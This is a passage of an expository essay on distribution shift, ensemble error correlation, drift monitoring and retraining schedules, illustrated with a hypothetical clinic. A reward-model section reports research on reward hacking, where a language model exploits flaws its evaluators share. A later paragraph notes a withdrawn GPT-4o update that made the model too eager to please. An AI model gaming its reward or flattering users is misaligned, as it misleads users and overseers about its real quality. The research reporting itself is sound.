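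By contrast, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways when writing computer code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, they had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. They measured how often two programs fail the same tests, not whether two wrong answers match, so the results don't strictly conflict. It is unclear whether progress in AI will make ensembles more or less diverse.

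Similar errors greatly reduce what a panel of models is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the effective number of votes was

9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such question. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time instead of the 99.99% that independence would imply. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible answers. But models also fail together on questions with clear answers. Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%.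 A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that they would all fail on about 2%. The gap is real, though 17 problems are too few to measure it precisely.

Forecasts of future events seem to be even more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

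### Reward models and the flaws they share

Shared errors do more damage when another system is optimised against the models that make them. For example, developers train a reward model on people's choices between answers so that it can score new ones, then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. This training causes a distribution shift, because the new answers become less and less like those that people compared. The language model may also learn to exploit the reward model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking.

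Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles prevent this. For each model size, they pretrained five networks that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times for every task. The resulting 25 reward models per task and size were almost equally accurate on data like the training data, but they gave different scores to the answers that optimisation produced, especially if the models came from different pretraining runs.

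The researchers then used these models to pick the best of many generated summaries, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with ones from the original system. It preferred the chosen summaries 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had picked them, 87.3% with an ensemble of five models that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that didn't. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have made some of the same errors, but a different language model also ranked ensembles above single reward models.

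Even in the more diverse ensembles, members shared flaws. After the language model was trained for helpfulness, about half of its answers were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long under one reward ensemble. Under another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. In each case, every member of the ensemble rewarded the habit, so none flagged it.

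Afrin and Shihab show why no analysis of the scores alone can reveal such flaws. One can write each score as

score = true quality + shared error + the member's own error.

The members' own errors make the scores differ, but the shared error raises or lowers them all equally. The scores would be the same if the shared error were zero and the answer really were better or worse by that amount. This is the two-worlds argument again, with evaluators in place of past records. Deciding between the two explanations requires evidence from outside the ensemble or a further assumption.

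The optimiser's curse shows how much a search can gain from errors that evaluators share. If a system generates 100 equally good answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a single evaluator whose errors have standard deviation σ will overrate the winner by about 2.5σ on average, as in the earlier example of 100 policies. Averaging ten independent evaluators reduces the overrating to 0.8σ, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 1.9σ. Longer optimisation can make the problem worse. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the combined judgment of several evaluators first became better at school mathematics, but with further training its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

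### Training the members to differ

Random seeds leave diversity to chance, so some methods train for it directly. They require every member to fit the labelled past cases and reward the members for giving different answers on other, unlabelled cases:

total loss = sum of the members' errors on past cases − λ × disagreement on the unlabelled cases,

where λ sets how strongly the method favours disagreement. Consider the classifier of waterbirds and landbirds that relies on the background. If the unlabelled photographs include waterbirds on land, one member can fit the training data by using the background and another by using the bird. They then disagree about those photographs, and a few labels are enough to choose between them.

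At the clinic, the builders would have to let some members fit the past less well, since the lab test is 10 points less accurate than the visit record. With two inputs that each have two values, there are 16 possible rules. Only four of them are right for at least 80% of past patients:

- follow the visit record
- follow the lab test
- predict illness if either input points to it
- predict illness only if both do

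All four give the same answer whenever the test and the record agree. Diversity training therefore can't make the members disagree about those patients without adding a member that was clearly worse on past data. In world A, half of all patients have inputs that agree, and the shared answer is wrong for a fifth of them, so 10% of all patients get a wrong diagnosis from every member.

More inputs would allow more diversity, but the members can differ only in how they use the inputs they have. If the records included the name of the booking system, it would be the same for every past patient, so the data would not show how to treat a new name. When the name changed, one member could keep relying on the visit record while another switched to the test, and they would start to disagree with the first patient under the new system. Without that column, no member can respond to the change directly,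 and the builders would think to add it only if they already suspected that booking mattered.

Adding many columns just in case also lets two members differ in how they use details such as the colour of a form or the day of the week. A method that rewards every disagreement equally cannot distinguish the differences that will matter from those that won't.

### The value of partial diversity

Ensembles can still help when their members' errors are not independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 language-model judges to check product descriptions for online shops. Their errors were so similar that the panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet it was more accurate than any single judge. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, a vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent errors would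 have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Chen likewise found that when the members are equally good, a diverse ensemble beats one whose members make similar errors.

A stronger objection is that the best single model often beats the vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Someone who knows which model is best should probably use it, but they can only judge that from past cases, and a shift can change the ranking. At the clinic, the model that does best on past data fails in world A.

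If the clinic combines its two models by tossing a coin whenever they disagree, it is right for 85% of patients before the change, 65% in world A and 70% in world B. Compared with following the visit record, this loses 5 points before the change but raises the worst result in these two worlds from 50% to 65%, close to the 67% that the best possible mixture of the two inputs can guarantee. Once the disagreements have doubled, the builders can also examine the patients on whom the models disagree, and a few confirmed diagnoses among them are usually enough to pick the right input.

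## What monitoring can detect, and when it needs labels

Growing disagreement between two models is one sign that the environment has changed. Operators can also monitor input statistics, the model's confidence, and its errors once labels arrive. Inputs and confidence are available immediately. Labels can take months, but they are the only direct evidence of whether the predictions are still right.

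### Comparing new inputs with old ones

With a two-sample test, one checks whether two sets of cases could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, describe how to do this for inputs as complicated as images:

1. Reduce each input to a few numbers, because tests on thousands of pixels are weak.
2. For each number, find the largest gap between its old and new cumulative distributions, and calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.
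3. If there are K numbers, raise an alarm only if the smallest of these probabilities is below 5%/K. Without this correction, more numbers would mean more false alarms.

In their tests on images, the best numbers to use were the output probabilities of a classifier already trained on the old data.

Which numbers the builders monitor also matters at the clinic. The new booking system changes neither input on its own, only how often the two agree, which falls from 74% of patients to 50%. The rule's outputs look normal too, since it still classifies half of the patients as ill. If the builders check 100 patients and raise an alarm when the inputs disagree for 38 or more, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.6% and the chance of detecting the change is 99.4%.

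Monitoring each input separately would also trigger alarms when the record is still accurate. If only 10% of patients were ill, positive tests would fall from 50% to 26% of patients and frequent visits from 50% to 18%. The clinic would get an alarm even though the record would still be right for 90% of patients, but it would get no alarm about the change that makes the record useless.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate the error in the new environment without labels. They suggest training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, then getting labels for the cases that look most typical of the new data. At the clinic, these are the patients whose inputs disagree. A few of their diagnoses are usually enough to tell world A, where the record has failed, from world B, where the lab test has failed.

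### Recognising a single unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is individually, so that a system trained only on pictures of cats and dogs can refuse to classify a photograph of an aeroplane. Most detectors base this score on either the model's uncertainty or the distance between the input's features and those of the training cases.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither one measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A distance-based detector rated a random dog image less familiar than a random image of the known kinds only 53.7% of the time; guessing would give 50%. The network had never needed to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats. Larger models and ensembles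 did not remove the problem.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no algorithm can learn to detect every possible kind of unfamiliar input from familiar cases alone. One reason is that the same input can sometimes come from either a familiar or an unfamiliar source, and a detector cannot classify it correctly in both cases. They also proved that detection can fail without this overlap. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) extended the theory in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* to the evaluation measures that researchers commonly use.

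Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are less pessimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They confirm that detection needs more than a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because any finite sample leaves gaps that could contain either. Detection becomes possible if every unfamiliar input is at least some known distance from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any input closer than that to a training case, and with enough training cases it will reject few familiar inputs. This linking assumption is plausible for aeroplanes among cats and dogs, but it fails at the clinic, where no patient's inputs look unusual.

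### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier usually gives a probability for each answer, and people can use these probabilities to estimate its accuracy before any labels arrive. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 old cases that it was not trained on. The method finds the confidence level that exactly 100 of these cases fall below. If 250 of 1,000 new cases fall below the same level, the estimated accuracy is 75%. The 100 old cases need not be the ones the model got wrong, since only the totals have to match. On various image and text datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

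At the clinic, a patient's inputs either agree, in which case the record is right 97% of the time on past data, or disagree, in which case it is right 69% of the time. After the change each group contains half of the patients, so the average confidence is

0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 69% = 83%.

The threshold method gives 81% if it breaks ties at random. The true accuracy is 50% in world A and 90% in world B. The inputs are identical in the two worlds, so no calculation that uses only the inputs and the old records can give the correct accuracy in both.

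Reweighting the old records also gave 83%, because both calculations assume that P(Y|X) has not changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this as a common assumption of methods that estimate performance without labels. Garg and colleagues proved that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Even someone who fully knows the old environment and the new distribution of inputs can identify an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if the assumptions leave a single possible P(Y|X) in the new environment. Estimating accuracy is therefore, in general, as hard as finding the best rule.

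Knowing that the shift is of a familiar type may not be enough to work out the new accuracy. Suppose half of all patients are ill, and a different test detects 90% of the ill and clears 70% of the healthy. It is then right for 80% of patients and positive for 60%. Later, the share of positive results falls to 42%. If this is a label shift, 20% of patients are now ill and the test is right for 74%. If it is a covariate shift, patients with a given result are as likely to be ill as before, and the test is right for 82%. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no method can estimate accuracy correctly in both cases from unlabelled data.

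A second model can also provide evidence. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that most estimators rely only on evidence from the model under test, whose biases become a bigger problem under shift. The paper adds a large pretrained model as another source, which helps to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

### When the inputs do not change at all

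The new booking system at least left a trace in the inputs. Some changes leave none. Suppose a harmless strain of the infection behind the illness replaces half of the cases. Its carriers visit as often as ill patients and get the same test results, but they are healthy. Every combination of inputs is exactly as common as before, yet the record's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 70%.

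The terms are for patients with neither strain, carriers of the harmless strain, and ill patients.

| Environment | Positive tests | Frequent visits | Inputs agree | Accuracy estimated from confidence | True accuracy of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 50% | 50% | 74% | 90% | 90% |
| World A (visit record fails) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83% | 50% |
| World B (lab test fails) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83% | 90% |
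| Only 10% of patients are ill | 26% | 18% | 74% | 90% | 90% |
| New infection imitates the illness | 60% | 60% | 79% | 91% | 72% |
| Harmless strain replaces half the cases | 50% | 50% | 74% | 90% | 70% |

In the last row, the first four columns are the same as before any change, so a monitor without labels cannot detect the change. When a new infection mimics the illness in a fifth of all patients, the estimated accuracy rises slightly while the true accuracy falls by 18 points.

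*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this on 1.37 million loans. When the relationship between borrowers' details and repayment changed but the details did not, all four label-free signals did not change at all. This result was guaranteed, because nothing the signals depend on had changed. The experiment therefore confirms the logic but does not show how common such changes are. Solozobov also cites a benchmark by Lukats and colleagues (2024), in which detectors without labels could find a change in P(Y|X) only if the inputs changed too.

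*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a realistic way for the relationship to change. A system learns to find mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites, one of which had deliberately selected notes likely to contain them. It also learns to recognise that site's style and to predict more mentions there. When the site starts sending ordinary notes, the system overestimates how many contain mentions. According to Tan and colleagues, the shift cannot be identified mathematically unless the source of the notes, or a measured proxy for it, has been recorded.

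### Counting errors as labels arrive

Once labels arrive, one can count errors, but repeated checks cause false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run once a week on a model that works well, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Even the clinic's agreement test, with a 0.6% rate, has a 25% chance.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use a sequential test, which stays valid however often one looks at the results:

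1. From labelled old cases, calculate an upper limit on the old error rate.
2. Choose an acceptable increase, such as 5 percentage points.
3. After each new label, calculate a lower limit on the average error rate since monitoring began. With high probability, this limit must stay below the true average at all times, and not just at one time chosen in advance.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower limit is above the upper limit plus the acceptable increase.

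The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most a limit chosen beforehand, such as 5%. This holds for any kind of shift, even if labels arrive late or in batches.

Some of the most sensitive limits come from imaginary bets. Suppose the clinic knows the record's old error rate was 10% and will accept up to 15%. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and, after each confirmed diagnosis, multiplies it by 0.5/0.15 = 3.33 if the record was wrong and by 0.5/0.85 = 0.59 if it was right. As long as the true error rate is 15% or less, the gambler's money does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches £20 is at most one in 20. Reaching £20 triggers the alarm, which typically happens in world A after about ten diagnosed patients. In world B, where the record is as good as ever, the alarm will probably never go off.

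These stakes suit an error rate near 50%. If the rate rose only to 25%, the gambler would tend to lose money. With the best stakes for that rate, the alarm would sound after about 90 patients. Because the best stakes depend on the error rate, practical methods adjust them as results come in.

A long period of good performance can also delay the alarm, because the test follows the average error since monitoring began. After 1,000 patients with an error rate of 10%, it takes 143 patients at 50% to push that average above 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas solve this by starting a new test at every patient and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This guarantees a minimum average time before the first false alarm, but no longer limits the chance of ever having one. If each test has a false-alarm probability of 0.1%, the average time is at least 1,000 patients. The gambler who starts on the day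 of the change then needs £1,000 to raise the alarm, which takes about 20 diagnosed patients.

Counting errors also avoids alarms over harmless shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a network that reads handwritten digits on images distorted in several ways. Only moving the digits, which looks like the mildest distortion to a person, consistently harmed the network enough to cause an alarm.

Tracking real errors means waiting for labels. According to Solozobov, banks may learn whether a payment was fraudulent only after 30 to 180 days, and whether a borrower repaid a loan only after one to three years. To avoid this wait, *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes a sequential test that uses estimated errors instead of real ones. At the clinic, an estimator trained on the old records would estimate the error rate at 17% in both worlds. If the limit were 15%, the test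 would eventually raise an alarm in world B, where the record is fine.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, point out that guarantees for such tests depend on assumptions that are difficult to validate. They combine many synthetic labels, which another model supplies, with a few true ones:

estimated error = error on unlabelled cases, judged by synthetic labels + average of (true error − synthetic error) on labelled cases.

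Suppose the clinic uses the lab test's result as the synthetic label. The record conflicts with the test for 50% of patients in both worlds. In world A the record is wrong for 50%, so the correction is zero, while in world B it is wrong for only 10%, so the correction is −40 points. The estimate is right on average in both worlds, but the true labels are needed to tell them apart. Synthetic labels make the estimate more precise if they are good and less precise if they are bad, so the method adjusts how much it relies on them.

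### Dividing a drop in performance into its causes

Monitoring can show that a model's errors have increased without showing why. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) considers a model that predicts whether people have jobs. It was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where it was trained, but for only 61% in Maryland. The people in Maryland may have differed from those in West Virginia, or similar people may have had different chances of being employed.

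One can compare the two relationships only for inputs that occur in both environments. The method therefore defines a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. To move from the old environment to the new one, it first replaces the old inputs with the shared ones, then the old relationship with the new one, and finally the shared inputs with the new ones. The three changes in error add up to the total drop in performance. The method needs some labels from the new environment, but fewer than training a new model would.

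The last column of the table shows this calculation for the visit record in world A, where the error rises by 40 points.

| Source of the extra errors | Recommended response | Clinic, world A |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar but difficult cases are more common | Give such cases more weight in the old data and refit | 3 points |
| The relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed | Collect new labels, or find an input that explains the change | 29 points |
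| Cases that were rare or absent in training are more common | Collect and label cases of that kind | 8 points |

Most of the drop comes from the changed relationship, so refitting to reweighted old data would be a mistake. The name of the booking system would be an input that explains the change, although the method can't identify it. When the harmless strain replaces half the cases, all 20 points come from the changed relationship.

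The division is partly a matter of convention. The new booking system produced all three parts of the clinic's drop, and a different shared distribution would give somewhat different figures. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky found that their qualitative conclusions did not depend much on which shared distribution they chose.

### False alarms, missed failures and delay

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data in which nothing changed. One detector was the population stability index, which is popular in credit scoring. It divides a variable into ten bins and adds up

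(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

over the bins, with an alarm at 0.2. With 50 cases a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days, and with 100 cases on 29. Small batches are a problem because random variation among 50 cases is enough to produce an average index of about 0.18. With 200 cases a day, there were false alarms on fewer than two days. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, hardly ever raised a false alarm, but it also missed nearly all the changes that Singh introduced. Singh concludes that stricter thresholds greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results show the same number with and without them.

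More data can cause the opposite problem, since a test on a very large sample detects changes too small to matter. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues (2022), in which every drift test gave a highly statistically significant result, but none of the drift detected was practically important.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, reports that repeated alerts that call for no action sometimes lead teams to ignore or disable their monitors. Of the 91 practitioners surveyed in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), 70% had encountered problems in systems already in use, most often with the model's performance. Respondents found alert thresholds hard to set, and many still monitored by hand. The survey recruited them through social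 media, direct messages and a paid panel, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

It is harder to say how often monitors miss real changes. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) explains that the timing of changes in real data is usually unknown, so researchers score detectors by adding artificial changes to real data. People learn that a monitor missed a real change only when they discover the failure in some other way.

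In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o language model too eager to please. Its automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the few users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, according to the company's account, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025).

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a slower discovery. Users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August 2025, but these reports were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, and found three faults in its infrastructure. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

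Something similar happened the next spring. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three unrelated changes to Anthropic's programming tool each affected different users at different times, so users complained of very different symptoms. One fault repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning and made it seem forgetful (Willison, 2026). LeadDev reports that before the company explained the problem, a user named Laurenzo had analysed 6,852 session files and concluded that the tool had become unreliable.

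In all three cases the company had changed its own product, which should make a failure easier to trace than one caused by a change in the outside world. Even so, users or testers noticed problems that the automated checks missed.

### What a metric leaves out

To choose a metric, people must decide in advance what kind of failure matters. *From model failure to system harm* mentions a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose alerts became less reliable over time, with more false positives. It warns that people can miss this kind of problem if they monitor only discrimination, meaning how well a model separates ill patients from healthy ones. If the illness became rarer at the clinic, for example, the visit record's discrimination would stay the same, but a larger share of its alerts would be false.

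People can monitor many quantities without a particular failure in mind. Suppose the clinic had 100 yes-or-no inputs and monitored how often each pair agreed. There are 4,950 pairs, so each would need a much stricter threshold. With roughly 150 patients instead of 100, the clinic could still detect a fall in one pair's agreement from 74% to 50% about 95% of the time. The builders would need to record both inputs and check pairs as well as single inputs, but they would not need to suspect the booking system. This monitoring would miss a cause that leaves no trace in the records.

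Reports from users and staff can cover things that nobody thought to measure, because people can describe whatever seems wrong. But patterns in the reports can be hard to recognise. Suppose a company receives 200 complaints a day, and a fault doubles the number from the 2% of users it affects. If complaints otherwise vary at random, the four extra complaints a day would take about 16 weeks to raise the total by three standard deviations. The same test would take about three days if it counted only complaints from the affected users, but someone would have to think of grouping the complaints that way.

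Relying only on people to report errors is also risky, since they may not notice them or bother to report them. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026), which considers systems that issue reports on normal X-rays without a radiologist, notes that people rarely report problems with medical devices and suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample of the images. Such an audit supplies labels even for images the system did not flag as uncertain, but it needs many labels if errors are rare. Radiologists would have to re-read about 5,500 images to distinguish a miss rate of 3 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000 with about a 5% chance of error either way.

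Reviews of individual incidents need fewer cases, because reviewers can look for causes instead of estimating rates. In the interview study *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), participants commonly reported that models failed when conditions changed, and the study lists new laboratory equipment as a possible cause. Someone in the hospital knows about such a change the day it happens. At the clinic, the receptionists would know about the new booking system but would have no reason to tell the model's builders unless someone reviewing a wrong diagnosis asked what had changed recently.

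## Periodic retraining and the cost of delay

Once people know that a model has stopped working, they usually retrain it by fitting it again to newer cases with known outcomes. Nobody needs to have foreseen the change, because retraining uses a sample from the new environment instead of a forecast of it. The clinic's builders, for example, could learn to drop the visit record without hearing about the new booking system. But retraining always comes late, because the sample can only include cases that the old model has already handled.

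### What a break costs the clinic

Suppose the clinic sees 1,000 patients a week, confirms each diagnosis after 8 weeks and retrains its model every 13 weeks. When the booking system changes, the visit record's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, which means 400 extra errors a week. The first useful labels arrive after 8 weeks. If the clinic has just retrained when they arrive, it waits another 13, and the total is

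400 × (8 + 13) = 8,400 extra errors.

If the change comes at a random point in the schedule, the average is 5,800 extra errors. Even continuous retraining would leave about 3,200, because a model can't be trained on diagnoses that haven't been made yet. Only getting diagnoses sooner can reduce that number. Retraining also can't restore the old accuracy, because the lab test is right for only 80% of patients. Of the 400 extra errors a week, 100 will continue after retraining.

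These figures assume that a few fresh labels are enough to change the rule, which is true if the builders look only at the newest patients. Most retraining mixes new cases with old ones. If a share s of the training cases come from after the change, the visit record is right for a share 0.9 − 0.4s of all the cases, and the test for 0.8. The retrained model keeps using the record until more than 25% of the training cases come from after the change.

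| Labelled cases used in training | Extra errors, continuous retraining | Extra errors, retraining every 13 weeks (worst case) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest few | 3,200 | 8,400 |
| Last year | 8,400 | 13,600 |
| Last five years | 29,200 | 34,400 |

Keeping less data helps the model adapt faster but leaves it with fewer examples, especially of rare conditions. A complication that affects one patient in 10,000 will appear about 26 times in five years of records but only about once in 13 weeks.

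### When to retrain, and how much to change

Suppose that one round of retraining costs as much as c errors, that a break occurs every b weeks on average, and that each break causes D avoidable errors a week until the next round. If the clinic retrains every w weeks, the average weekly cost is

c/w + D × w/(2b),

which is lowest when w = √(2bc/D). The label delay adds the same amount whatever the interval. With c = 100, D = 300 and a break every five years, the best interval is about 13 weeks. If breaks come once every 20 years, it is 26 weeks. The builders don't have to know what will break, but they do have to estimate how often something will and how much harm it will do.

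Instead of following a schedule, a team can retrain whenever a monitor raises an alarm. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) object that alarms ignore the cost of retraining, including experts' time and the risk of deploying a new model. Their method uses the record of earlier models to forecast the accuracy of the current model and a retrained one, then compares the total costs. On electricity price data, a standard drift detector retrained once on average, whether the cost of retraining was low or high. The new method retrained 2.5 times on average when the cost was low and 0.1 times when it was high. The best schedule in hindsight would have retrained 5.6 times at the low cost and never at the high cost. The method had the lowest combined cost on six of seven datasets, but it relies on patterns in past performance and can't anticipate a break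 unlike any before.

Updating a model after a detected shift in its inputs can still work better than updating it at fixed intervals. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) simulated both for a model that predicts deaths in seven Toronto hospitals, over a period that included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and found that updating after a detected shift gave better results. The best version trained on the previous 60 days of data, which allowed for delays in labels, but the researchers warn that the best settings will differ elsewhere.

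At the clinic, an alarm of this kind would sound within a day or so, and the builders would then wait 8 weeks for diagnoses. They would not have to wait for the next scheduled retraining, which would reduce the loss to about 3,200. If they could also get a few diagnoses confirmed within a week, the loss would be below 500. But an alarm that uses only inputs does not sound when a harmless strain replaces half of the cases, which is a reason to keep a schedule as well. *ExLightNet*, on detecting attacks on networks of small household devices, describes combining the two by retraining every quarter, or earlier if a warning signal crosses a threshold. A new model replaces the old one only if it does better on validation data. This protects users from a bad update, but the clinic would keep the old rule unless more than a quarter of the validation patients came from after the change.

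Teams must also decide how much of the model to change. *Learning from drops*, a paper on using AI with liquid biopsies for cancer, recommends matching the update to the kind of deterioration and the amount of new data. If a model still ranks patients correctly but its probabilities are too high or too low, adjusting its baseline may be enough. If the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, developers may have to re-estimate some or all of the model.

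Both cases can occur at the clinic. If the illness becomes rarer, affecting 10% of patients instead of 50%, dividing the odds of illness by nine corrects the probabilities for all four combinations of test and visits. For patients with a positive test and frequent visits, for instance, the probability falls from 97% to 80%. After the booking change, no single factor can correct all the probabilities, because the probability should fall from 69% to 20% for patients with a negative test and frequent visits but rise from 31% to 80% for those with a positive test and infrequent visits.

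### While the labels are missing

*Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how late labels affect models that keep learning from a stream of images. On one large dataset, where the task is to identify where a photograph was taken, accuracy was 20.2% when labels arrived immediately and 11.7% when they arrived 100 steps late. About half of that loss came from the first 10 steps of delay, so slightly shortening a long delay may achieve little.

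More computation recovered only part of the loss. Csaba and colleagues also tried 12 existing methods that learn from the newest, unlabelled images. With the same computing budget, none did better than training on the late labels alone. Their own method, which trains on the old labelled images that most resemble the new unlabelled ones, did better and in some tests recovered all of the loss. Like reweighting, this works only if similar cases still have similar labels, so after the booking change it would reinforce the wrong rule at the clinic.

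Early results can sometimes substitute for later ones, as in Bansak and colleagues' work on asylum seekers. In their model, this reduces the error from older shifts, but the shift between the latest observed group and the current one equally affects every method they compare.

### Keeping up with a changing environment

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, worked out how well any procedure can follow an environment that keeps changing. They measure its performance by regret, the extra loss compared with someone who knows the best action at every step:

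regret = sum over steps of (loss of the chosen action − loss of the best action at that step).

A variation budget, V, limits how much the environment can change over T steps. The change at each step is the largest change in any action's expected loss, and these changes can add up to at most V. The new booking system raises the visit record's error rate by 0.4 and leaves the test's unchanged, so it adds 0.4 to the total. The total can come from a few jumps or many small changes. The theory covers unknown unknowns to the extent that nobody has to know in advance when the changes will come or what will cause them.

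The procedure that Besbes and colleagues analyse is a form of periodic retraining, which restarts a learning algorithm every Δ steps. For convex losses, whose graphs have no separate valleys in which a search could get stuck, the regret is at most

T/√Δ + 2ΔV,

leaving out constants that depend on the problem. Frequent restarts increase the first term, because the algorithm has few cases to learn from each time. Rare restarts increase the second, because its data are out of date. With the best choice of Δ, regret is of the order of V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), and no procedure can improve on that order in general. If the losses also curve upwards strongly enough around the best action, the order improves to √(V × T).

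With 4,000 steps and a budget of 1, the best Δ is 100 and the bound is 600, or 0.15 per step. With 32,000 steps and the same budget, the best Δ is 400 and the bound falls to 0.075 per step. But if the budget grows in proportion to the number of steps, from 1 to 8, the bound stays at 0.15 per step however long the procedure runs. Besbes and colleagues prove that when change per step does not shrink, every procedure's worst-case regret grows in proportion to time, so no algorithm can guarantee that average regret will approach zero. If the environment can change by 0.25 at every step, the bound is uninformative, because it allows a regret of 1.5 per step when no error can add more than 1.

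Slow but endless change is less serious. If error rates kept moving by two percentage points every 52,000 patients, the bound would never shrink, but it would be only about 1.7 points per patient. The theory also assumes feedback after every step, so these figures are too optimistic for a clinic that waits 8 weeks for labels.

### How fast models decay in practice

In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) simulated five years of use at a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. The model uses arrival records to predict how many children will need a bed. The table gives the model's average error in the daily number of beds.

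| Retraining | Average error (beds) |
|---|---|
| Every week | 2.57 |
| Every month | 2.73 |
| Every two months | 2.88 |
| Every three months | 3.69 |
| Every six months | 3.53 |
| Every year | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 5.86 |
| Never | 7.69 |

The difference between weekly and monthly retraining was not statistically significant. Monthly retraining needed a quarter of the computation, although a full round took only about five minutes. Without retraining, the error rose from 2.73 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024. The inputs changed most from early 2022, when Western Australia had its first large wave of COVID-19. A hospital soon knows which children it has admitted, so label delay hardly matters. Users of prediction models who wait longer for outcomes should expect less benefit from frequent retraining.

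*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found no difference between quarterly and half-yearly retraining at another hospital in the Perth area. Both schedules reduced the average error from 7.4 beds to between 4.0 and 4.5, but the error still rose over the six years. The researchers suggest that recent changes may have had too little weight because each round used all the data collected so far. A clinic that retrains on five years of records could have the same problem.

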